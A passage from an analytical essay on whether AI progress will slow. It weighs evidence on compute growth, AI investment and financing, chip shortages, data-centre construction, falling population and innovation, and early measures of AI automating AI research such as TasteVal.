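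Longer training runs supplied a third of past growth in training compute, but their share is smaller on recent figures. Without their 1.4-fold yearly contribution, fivefold yearly growth would fall to 3.6-fold, and a thousandfold increase in training compute would take 5.4 years instead of 4.3. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips per run. If AI itself doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the best length for a training run would fall to under five months, so faster improvement in AI would slow the growth of training compute.

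It is not known whether training runs have stopped getting longer, because companies publish little about their best models and Epoch AI has only limited data on the closed models released since early 2025.

### Extrapolating Nvidia's revenue

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) uses revenue instead of hardware to estimate when AI could do all remote work, meaning any job that people can do from home. Such jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. He multiplies this by four to get a world total of about $30 trillion, then lowers it to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He then extrapolates Nvidia's revenue until it reaches that level.

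Nvidia sold about $100 billion of AI chips in 2024, and this revenue would need to double between seven and eight times to reach the level required for full automation. At one doubling a year, that would take 7 to 8 years. But since early 2023 the revenue had grown linearly, with each quarter adding about $20 billion to the yearly rate, and at that pace full automation would take some 250 years. Erdil considered this far too pessimistic and chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the seventh then takes more than eight years. His median estimate for full automation was about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten years.

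His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, doubled at most twice in the following quarter-century. The $20 trillion threshold is more doubtful. AI that replaced office workers would probably cost much less than their wages, and Nvidia would receive only part of the money, so its revenue might never come near $20 trillion even if AI did all the work.

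Nvidia's AI sales have not followed the straight-line forecast, under which their percentage growth would have fallen steadily. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that growth had settled at about 70% a year by May 2026. Sales have not followed the fast exponential either. At 70% a year, sales of $100 billion in 2024 would reach $20 trillion in 2034. Sales have more than doubled since 2024, so on Erdil's middle path the growth rate should have dropped by about a third. It apparently has not, but two years of data are too few to settle a twenty-year forecast.

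In 2025 he estimated that AI revenue was about $10,000 a year per H100 or equivalent chip, and that this figure had not risen since 2023 despite much better models. This is one of his less noticed claims, and it has held up well. A year later the generative AI industry had revenue of about $175 billion a year, and the world had chips equal to about 20 million H100s. That is just under $9,000 per H100 equivalent, or less if chips delivered since the start of the year are included. The comparison is rough because many of those chips do other work, such as choosing advertisements. But it suggests that AI revenue has grown mainly because there are more chips. If so, a shortage of chips would hold back the revenue that pays for the next ones.

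### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

So far companies have become less cautious about increasing their spending as the sums have grown, the opposite of what Edelman and Ho expected. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to invest $720–740 billion in the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. About a third of Amazon's spending was outside its cloud business, so the total overstates investment in AI somewhat. Professional analysts underestimated the increase. Their average forecast for the year's AI investment rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, The Next Web (2026) reported.

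OpenAI is a more direct test, because Edelman and Ho based their estimate on its spending. They estimated that this spending grew 2.2-fold a year, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If accumulating lead times had begun to slow growth, it would by now have fallen to about 1.8-fold a year. But OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30%, which explains some of the increase but far from all of it.

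This part of the forecast has been wrong so far. The 2035 date could still be right, but it is now harder to defend. At its present pace, OpenAI would go from $50 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2029. It would take until 2035 only if growth slowed to an average of 40% a year.

Caution also turned out to be expensive. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warned in December 2025 that some rivals were taking too much risk, and said the following February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less. According to Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Anthropic had underestimated demand and would probably suffer for it. That spring, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. Amodei had behaved much as Edelman and Ho predicted investors would,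 and the result gives other companies a reason not to do the same.

### Who pays

The returns are also less uncertain than they were. In 2025 Anthropic expected costs of about $9.7 billion and revenue of $4.5 billion, according to projections that Epoch AI used. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Revenue has gone from less than half of total costs to well above spending on compute, although Anthropic has other costs and its revenue includes the share that cloud companies keep when they sell its models.

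Revenue growth may have slowed during 2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. You and Bye warn that the reported dates and amounts are too rough to rely on, and even the slower doubling was faster than growth in 2025.

The large technology companies that build most of the data centres are under more strain. Epoch AI calculated in June that investment by the five largest was growing 70% a year while the cash from their businesses grew 23%, so investment would exceed cash around the third quarter. Fitzgerald's figures for four of the five suggest that this projection was about right. Their free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google and Meta reached that point earlier than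 the trend Epoch AI extrapolated, which implied early 2027 for Google and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. However, a European fine and a large purchase of inventory added to Google's deficit.

Companies in this position have to borrow, sell shares or lease more of what they use, and FactSet (2026) describes them doing all three. Heavy spending can worry shareholders. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost almost 13% of its value, about $500 billion, in one day in October. Spending was one reason, but earnings had also missed forecasts and growth in search advertising had slowed.

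Lenders have been more willing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use, most of it arranged when the company had revenue of around $9 billion a year. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's AI chips. Lenders release that money in about 16 stages as equipment is delivered, without requiring evidence of profits. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, guarantees most of the loan. The guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest, while lenders wanted 8.5% for $4.5 billion without a guarantee.

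Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2027, but the conclusion rests on one company, and the guarantees come from suppliers that are making large commitments elsewhere. Google backs the rent on the data centres while its free cash flow is negative. By the end of September, it had also promised $924 billion in future purchases. Companies making commitments on that scale are no longer waiting for the results of one stage before ordering the next, which removes much of the delay in Edelman and Ho's model. These commitments also mean that a disappointing year could affect many companies at once.

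### Not enough chips to go round

There is a shortage of compute. If money were the main limit, there should instead be spare capacity or falling prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

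Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens AI companies process has been growing about tenfold. The most advanced Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 could have produced 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long ones that AI agents often make. Estimated demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so there was enough capacity for ordinary questions but perhaps not for agents. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because much of the growth in tokens may come from small, cheap models.

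The shortage is evidence against the view that a lack of customers will soon end the boom. It supports the other half of Edelman and Ho's argument, that physical capacity arrives too slowly. It may affect training first, because companies can use the same chips either to train new models or to serve paying customers.

### What builders have finished

Construction has so far been quicker than the pessimists expected. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days, when a data centre of that size normally takes one to two years. Edelman and Ho treated this case as an exception. They cited Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, with completion in late 2029 or 2030, as an example of how slow very large projects would be. By June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, about two years earlier. That would fit the construction time of two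 to three years in Edelman and Ho's table. Abilene was also roughly on schedule, with half its planned capacity running in May.

The largest sites show no sign yet of slower growth. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. Since August 2024, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months. The seven-month estimate is based on only ten observations from a handful of sites, so it is compatible with the earlier nine-month trend.

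Growth in the size of the largest data centre has paused, though. In June, Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and nothing much larger to open until the second half of 2027, when Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would bring the record back to trend. If Hyperion opens on time, the record will have grown 2.2-fold a year since Colossus 2. If it opens a year late, that falls to 1.6-fold, which would closely resemble the slowdown Edelman and Ho predicted. Delays have already affected Microsoft, which recently cut $5 billion from its planned investment for 2026 because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

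Chip factories have the longest lead times in the table, but whether these will slow the growth of compute has not been properly tested. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, not the processors themselves. One of Nesov's readers estimated that AI used only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production, so chip designers could still take capacity from phones and other products. Another reader expected factories to become a limit around 2028. Suppliers can still expand quickly. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Power supply and local bans on data centres could also cause delays.

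### When the leading companies have taken their share

The world's new computing capacity has been growing more slowly than that of the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold each quarter provide 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier, down from about six times in 2023. Most of that drop came after the rush that followed ChatGPT, and the evidence of any further slowing since 2024 is not statistically significant. The estimate also agrees with the spending data, since spending 70% more each year and getting 49% more computing power per dollar gives about 2.5 times as much computing power.

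OpenAI's compute has meanwhile grown about fourfold a year. It was able to grow faster than the world's total because it started with a small share. OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half. These developers can still rent or buy chips that would otherwise go to other companies, but not indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% after five.

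From then on, their compute cannot grow faster than the world's. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes seven and a half years, compared with five at fourfold growth. To keep up fourfold growth, total investment would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of the world economy. Even if investment grew by 70% a year, it would reach nearly $5 trillion in 2030.

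This is a better argument than any of the forecasts from 2025, because it does not depend on investors being timid or builders being slow. It implies that compute growth would slow around the end of the decade but not stop, since companies would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving. The argument would not hold if AI revenue kept tripling each year, which You and Bye point out would bring it to the size of today's world economy in about six years. They do not consider that a reasonable forecast, but revenue anywhere near that level would pay for the computers, and AI would by then have transformed the economy.

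## The case that a shrinking population will end innovation first

Some economists worry that a shrinking population could stop AI progress for good. New technology comes from people's ideas, and the number of people will probably peak this century and then fall. If innovation fades before anyone has built transformative AI, people may never build it. This process would be much slower than shortages of chips, money or construction capacity, which would slow AI within a few years.

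### Why growth needs more and more researchers

Ideas differ from most other goods because any number of people can use the same one at once. A better way of rotating crops can raise harvests everywhere, while a tractor can work in only one field at a time. A larger population therefore tends to make each of its members richer, because more people may discover something useful to everyone.

But ideas also get harder to find. The research effort behind Moore's law, for example, has risen 18-fold. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Charles Jones, one of the economists who measured that rise, puts both effects into one equation.

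growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the stock of knowledge, N is the number of people who produce ideas, and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 3/4, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate of knowledge by only 68%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time knowledge doubles, if the number of researchers stays the same.

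Knowledge can grow at a steady rate only if N^λ rises as fast as A^β. When the number of researchers grows at a rate n and knowledge at a rate g, these two quantities grow at λn and βg, so

g = λn ÷ β

Long-run growth is therefore proportional to growth in the number of researchers, which eventually depends on population growth because the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same relationship with λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, so research effort has to grow 4% a year to raise productivity by 1.25% a year. With a constant number of researchers, knowledge would still increase without limit, but its growth rate would fall towards zero.

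### A ceiling on knowledge

If the number of researchers falls, knowledge has an upper limit. This is easiest to see when λ and β are both 1, because the amount of knowledge added each year is then simply proportional to the number of researchers. Call today's stock of knowledge 100 and suppose it is growing 1% a year, so that researchers add 1 unit this year. If their number falls 0.5% a year, they add 0.995 units next year, about 0.99 the year after, and so on. However long they continue, these additions sum to no more than

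1 ÷ 0.005 = 200

Knowledge approaches 300, three times today's level, and never passes it. For other values, with researchers declining at a rate η, the general formula is

ceiling ÷ today's knowledge = (1 + βg ÷ λη)^(1/β)

Bloom and colleagues' estimates suggest a β of about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 3/4. The ceiling is then only 1.9 or 2.5 times today's level. In older growth models ideas do not get harder to find at all, so β is zero, and the ceiling rises to 7.4 times. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards stop rising while the population dwindles. They do not fall, and the approach to the ceiling is very slow. On his values for β, knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway there. (He gives these times alongside a population decline of 1% a year, but they match a decline of 0.5%.)

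### Hanson's innovation pause

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, the economist Robin Hanson turns this kind of reasoning into a forecast, starting from the size of the economy instead of the number of researchers. People try the easiest and most valuable innovations first, which slows growth, but a richer world can pursue more of them, which speeds it up. Growth has long been roughly exponential, so he infers that the two effects roughly cancel out. He then treats total innovation so far as proportional to all economic activity so far.

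In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson expects world population to peak in about thirty years and the economy to shrink with it. A smaller economy would also lose economies of scale, since companies would have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of an expensive factory. Innovation would then "grind to a halt" and not restart until well after fertility had recovered, plausibly many centuries later. Cheap human-level AI would prevent this, but only if it came before the decline had gone too far.

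To estimate how much innovation is left, he supposes that the economy doubles every D years until it suddenly switches to halving every H years, forever. Everything it produces after the switch adds up to a finite amount, which is proportional to H. An economy that had kept growing would produce an amount proportional to D × (2^(T/D) − 1) over T years. Setting the two equal gives

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

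T is the number of years of ordinary growth that would bring as much innovation as the entire declining future. World output has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. Adding the 30 years before the switch gives these totals:

| Children per woman | Halving time of the economy (H) | T | Innovation left, in years of ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 | 73 |
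| 1.77 | 120 years | 62 | 92 |

(Hanson gives 1.68 children for the slowest decline, which would be right if replacement fertility were 2.0 instead of 2.1.) He thinks achieving human-level AI in that time would be quite a challenge. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he calls it an "off chance" and expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to repopulate the world eventually.

His numbers imply that innovation would slow but not "halt", as one reader of *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* objected. By the time of the switch, the economy would be about 2.4 times its present size. With a halving time of 60 years, it would take another 75 years to shrink back to where it is now. More than a century from today, people would still be finding innovations as often as they do now, although each would add a smaller percentage to a larger stock.

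The economy also may not start shrinking when the population does, because output per person may still be rising. Hanson grants this but still uses population as a stand-in for the size of the economy. In Jones's model, if knowledge is growing 1% a year when the population begins to fall by 0.5% a year, total output keeps rising for another 27 to 58 years, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the population falls by 1% a year instead, output starts shrinking at once. Hanson's timing is therefore plausible only if the population falls steeply from the beginning.

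### Fewer potential innovators

In *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, Kenny (2023) reaches a milder conclusion and gives more reasons for it. The title refers to the economist Julian Simon, who in 1981 attributed rising living standards to human talent. Kenny agrees but thinks talent is running short, because the world is producing fewer workers and especially fewer potential innovators.

Kenny argues that as technology advances, innovation depends less on the number of people and more on their education. The inventor of the stirrup had to understand horses and know something about leather and iron, whereas the developers of the Covid-19 vaccines needed doctoral-level knowledge of RNA and much else. No single person can learn everything that such a project requires, so researchers have to work in teams and spend time coordinating. More schooling made up for this for a while, but education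 levels in rich countries are now rising considerably more slowly. He also points to ageing researchers, a growing dislike of risk, and demand for innovation in services, where productivity is particularly hard to raise.

Kenny expects progress to slow considerably but not to stop while there are still people, and he sees no reason to panic. His view is easier to defend than Hanson's prediction that innovation will halt, because most of Kenny's argument would hold even if the population never shrank. It is also much less precise, since he gives no date or size for the slowdown and admits that patents and productivity statistics are poor measures of technology.

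### When the population will peak

Hanson's thirty-year estimate is far earlier than the official forecast. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its central projection is that the population will reach 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD, a sustainable development research institute.

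Newer estimates are closer to Hanson's. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Wood Mackenzie considers a similar possibility in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026). The central scenario in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the research institute IIASA, falls in between.

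| Projection | Peak | Population at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie, possible case | 2053 | 8.9 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, in Aris | About 2056 | About 9 billion |
| IIASA, central scenario | About 2080 | Not given |
| United Nations, central projection | Mid-2080s | 10.3 billion |

Recent birth data support the earlier dates. Aris reports that in 37 countries with new data, parents had 9.3% fewer children than the UN had projected. Thompson reports in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that the UN projected 350,000 births in South Korea for 2023, but there were only 230,000. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that his own forecast matches the UN's low-fertility scenario almost exactly. He also said that data from parts of sub-Saharan Africa are much less reliable, and fertility there will largely decide when the peak comes.

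The decline may be gentle at first. In IIASA's central scenario, the population falls only 2.4% between the peak and 2100, then 58% from 2100 to 2300, or roughly 0.4% a year. Forecasts that far ahead are close to guesses, and IIASA's four scenarios for 2300 range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* describes another study whose median is still 10.4 billion in 2200. Fertility could also recover, and *Long-term population projections* (2024) includes a recovery among its scenarios. In the abstract quoted in *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that they see no economic force that would cause one.

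Jones notes, however, that living standards depend on the combined population of the countries that create ideas, rather than on world population, and those countries will shrink first. In *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces*, Pritchett (2026) expects the population aged 15 to 64 to fall in the richest countries, China and the former Soviet Union over the coming decades. A summary from MIT cites a projection that China's working-age population will drop from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100. That is a decline of about 1.4% a year, nearly three times as fast as in the simple example above. A shortage of researchers could therefore begin well before the world's population peaks.

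### More researchers from fewer people

The number of researchers can grow while the population shrinks if a larger share of people go into research. This shift has already been happening on a large scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research effort grows 4% a year, more than four times the current growth rate of world population. Well under 1% of the world's people work as researchers, so the share can still rise a lot. If the population falls by 0.5% a year, doubling that share would keep the number of researchers at or above its present level for nearly 140 years.

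Education could supply more researchers. Guillaume Marois of IIASA and his colleagues measured the world's productive capacity by weighting its working-age population by the amount and quality of its schooling. In their central scenario, the weighted total rises until 2100, although the number of working-age people starts to fall after mid-century. Asia's share of this total rose from 33% in 1970 to 60% in 2020, and Africa's could reach a third by 2100 if its schools keep improving. More people with a secondary education does not necessarily mean more people at the frontier of chip design, but China's rise from a minor contributor to a leading one in many fields shows how quickly a country can begin to produce many new ideas.

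None of this sustains growth permanently. Keeping the number of researchers constant removes the ceiling, but growth still slows as ideas get harder to find. On the values in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, productivity growth would eventually fall from 1.25% to about 0.3% a year even if research effort grew as fast as today's world population, a little under 1% a year. Most of the slowdown would then come from the share of researchers no longer rising, and only the last 0.3 percentage points from the population no longer growing. Some models give more optimistic results. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), output per person can still rise while the population falls, if the research channel is strong enough.

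### Whether innovation follows population

The historical link between population and technology could run from technology to population. A reader of *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* argued that innovation made population growth possible by feeding more people and keeping them alive, and that better institutions could produce more innovation even with a tenth of today's population. Causation probably runs both ways. Fewer people could therefore still mean fewer ideas, but the size of that effect is hard to estimate from history.

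*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) challenges this argument most directly. It compares birth rates in 1950 with economic growth from 1970 to 2020. Countries with one fewer birth per 100 people ended up with about 27% more output per working-age adult, and their total output was no lower. Acemoglu and colleagues think a scarcity of young workers led companies to adopt labour-saving technology.

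Noah Smith, an economics blogger, is unconvinced. He points out that the result for countries loses statistical significance once the economists control for education, urbanisation and region, and that failing to find a loss of total output doesn't show there was none. He also quotes Fernández-Villaverde's warning that today's lowest birth rates have no precedent. At 1.56 children per woman, about 40% of a population remains after a century, compared with about 3.5% at 0.75.

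Even if the finding is right, it does not contradict Jones. A country with few children can use inventions from everywhere else, so comparing countries shows which ones adopt technology fastest, not how many ideas the world produces. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that countries with more deaths overall in the Second World War later had lower output per worker, while those with more military deaths, mostly of young men, had higher output. This gives Jones tentative support, because it suggests that losing people in general is harmful and that only a shortage of the young encourages automation. But civilian deaths were highest where the war also destroyed cities and governments, and that destruction may explain the lower output.

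### Ageing, trade and chips

*Dueling Lines*, a post on the forum The Motte, argues that ageing populations could stop AI much sooner by breaking up world trade. It relies on the geopolitical writer Peter Zeihan, who expects ageing countries to have too few workers and too many retired people to sustain the global economy. According to the post, making advanced chips requires a rich, educated and globalised civilisation, and no single country could produce enough chips and energy for AGI. On this view, a breakdown in trade would prevent AGI unless AGI arrived first and supplied the missing labour, in which case trade would survive.

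Advanced AI chips do depend on international trade. Taiwan makes most of them with Dutch machines, Japanese materials and American designs, while South Korea makes much of the memory, and all five places have fertility below replacement. The weak step in the post's argument is the claim that ageing will make this trade collapse, for which it gives no data. Japan's working-age population has been shrinking since the 1990s, yet it is still one of the main suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Countries with lower birth rates have also moved towards high-tech exports, according to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026).

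Chipmaking also needs relatively few people. TSMC employs roughly 100,000, and an industry this profitable can outbid others for scarce engineers. One forum commenter noted that people 150 years ago thought mass famine from overpopulation was just as inevitable. A war over Taiwan or a trade dispute could cut off the supply of chips before 2030, but neither depends on birth rates.

### How far ahead the argument reaches

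The simple version of Jones's model, with λ and β both 1, gives a sense of how long a falling population takes to matter. Suppose knowledge is growing 1% a year now, and that AI requires some multiple of today's knowledge. The number of years until researchers reach that level depends on whether their number grows, stays constant or begins to fall today:

| Knowledge required | Researchers grow 1% a year | Constant number | Researchers fall 0.5% a year |
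|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times today's | 18 years | 20 years | 21 years |
| 1.5 times | 41 years | 50 years | 58 years |
| 2 times | 69 years | 100 years | 139 years |
| 4 times | 139 years | 300 years | Never |

A decline in the number of researchers hardly delays milestones that are within about twenty years. A milestone that a constant number of researchers would reach in 50 years is delayed by 8 years, and one they would reach in a century is delayed by 39. A still more distant milestone can become permanently unreachable. The table also exaggerates the near-term effect, because the number of researchers is still rising. AI research is a tiny field that can keep growing by hiring people from other fields.

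Most AI forecasts fall well within the period when population makes little difference. The Metaculus median for general AI is 2030, and the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, before the earliest projected peak in world population. Their date for full automation of labour, 2116, is about when innovation would end under Hanson's slowest decline. The argument matters mainly to people who think transformative AI needs several more generations of scientific progress. For them, it is a good reason to move some probability from "very late" to "never", unless AI well short of transformative can do enough of the research to replace the missing people.

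## The case that forecasters' trends will hold

Forecasters who extrapolate from past growth accept most of the facts behind these arguments. Transistors are shrinking more slowly, data centres cost more each year, and ideas are getting harder to find. But all of this was already true while training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. These forecasters also think AI has begun to supply skilled research work and money for more chips, both of which pessimists expect to run short.

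### Whether each input can last until 2030

Growth in compute has so far not slowed, despite several forecasts that it would, including Vinding's in 2021 and Edelman and Ho's in 2025. The fullest defence of the trend is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025. It assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious obstacle, then looks for one in each input.

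| Input | Yearly growth | On trend in 2030 | Why Epoch AI thinks this is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 4–5-fold | 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times the 2025 level | The inputs below can keep up |
| Cost of training a leading model | 2–3-fold | About $200 billion of hardware | AI companies' revenue was tripling each year |
| Training data | 2.7-fold | All public human-written text, or more | Companies can use video and AI-generated data |
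| Computing power of all AI chips | 2.3-fold | About 64 times the 2025 level | One training run needed only 2.5% of the total |
| Power for the largest run | 2.1-fold | About 10 gigawatts | Companies can split a run between sites |

Human-written text is the input most likely to run out. Epoch AI estimates the public stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Images, audio and video might increase it tenfold. Models can also generate their own training data where a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek seems to have turned tens of millions of tokens of human data into trillions of tokens for training its R1 model. Epoch AI is unsure how far this method will extend to work that is harder to check.

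Training also competes for chips with serving paying customers. Epoch AI doubts that customers will crowd it out. Heavy demand can be a reason to train more, because a better-trained model needs less computation to give an equally good answer. Very roughly, using ten times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for each answer to a tenth. A company that uses 100 units of compute to answer users and 1 to train could instead use 10 for each, and get the same quality with 20 units rather than 101.

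Some people who say that scaling has "hit a wall" mean that extra compute no longer improves a model's predictions of text as reliably as before. Epoch AI found little public evidence of this. Others mean that better predictions no longer make models more useful, but in 2025 the first models well beyond GPT-4's scale scored about as well as the trend implied. Epoch AI does accept that each further increase in scale is harder to finance and build.

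Epoch AI's own list of what could break the trend includes a loss of confidence among investors, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how companies develop AI, especially the automation of research. Only the last would be likely to speed up progress. Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty, because companies have to pay for capacity long before they know what it will earn.

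Even if each input could stay on trend, they might not all do so. The same problem arose with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps, except that here the optimists need several things to go right. If four inputs each had an independent 85% chance of staying on trend, all four would do so only 52% of the time, although strong demand for AI would help all four.

The leading companies' rising share of the world's chips also limits how long the trend can continue beyond 2030. Suppose the largest run's compute grows 4.5-fold a year, entirely from using more and better chips, while the world's total grows 2.3-fold. A run that needed 2.5% of the world's AI computing power in 2025 would then need about 70% in 2030. If the world's total instead grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has since measured, the run would need about 40% in 2030 and would reach 100% in less than two more years at the same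 pace.

### How much research AI already does

*AI in 2030* says automated research could make progress faster than projected. A year later, AI companies were publishing figures on automated research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work.

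The Decoder reported that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into the company's products and systems. Anthropic said in a securities filing that the third-quarter figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

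The companies choose the definitions and make the measurements themselves. Anthropic's 26% comes from ratings by its own models, which may give AI too much credit. That would inflate the level, but it could hardly produce a rise from under 1% in six months unless the standard also changed. METR (2026) thought an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size and framing and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR had much better access for its later assessment of research speed at Anthropic, but the public cannot see most of the evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public knowledge of automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

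Code is the weakest of these measures. A post from Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value. Anthropic's figures support this doubt. Code output per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters, but nobody has suggested that research sped up as much.

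### TasteVal

A better test comes from outside the large AI companies. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The experts had recently worked at places including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each problem, and only the best attempt counted.

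The test separates choosing experiments from programming them. A person or a model acted as the "Researcher", who proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out in every case, without knowing whether the Researcher was human. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn then measured how quickly each side reached the same score:

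compute multiplier = chip-hours the best expert needed ÷ chip-hours the model needed

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much chip time as the best expert. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

The three-month doubling is easy to misread, because the quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled at a steady rate, about every 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because scores tend to level off towards the end of an attempt. If an expert spends the last 20 hours making a small improvement, a model that is only slightly better can reach the same score in half the time.

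Each problem also came with a quick, reliable score, which researchers at the frontier rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with visible scores, so comparing them with the model is unfair to the model, and four problems are too few to measure the drop precisely. The people who made the best human attempts also checked how much results varied by chance, which models often didn't do.

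None of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' solutions did either. The test shows that AI can be better than good researchers at improving on known methods in a limited time, but it provides no evidence about who would invent the next important method.

### Choosing the problem

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem, but scientists also have to decide which problems are worth working on. AI seems to be weaker at this. Anthropic tested whether models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals was better. The best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

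Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models identified broad directions well but were far weaker on concrete approaches. This method penalises good ideas that nobody pursued, so it may understate what the models can do. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

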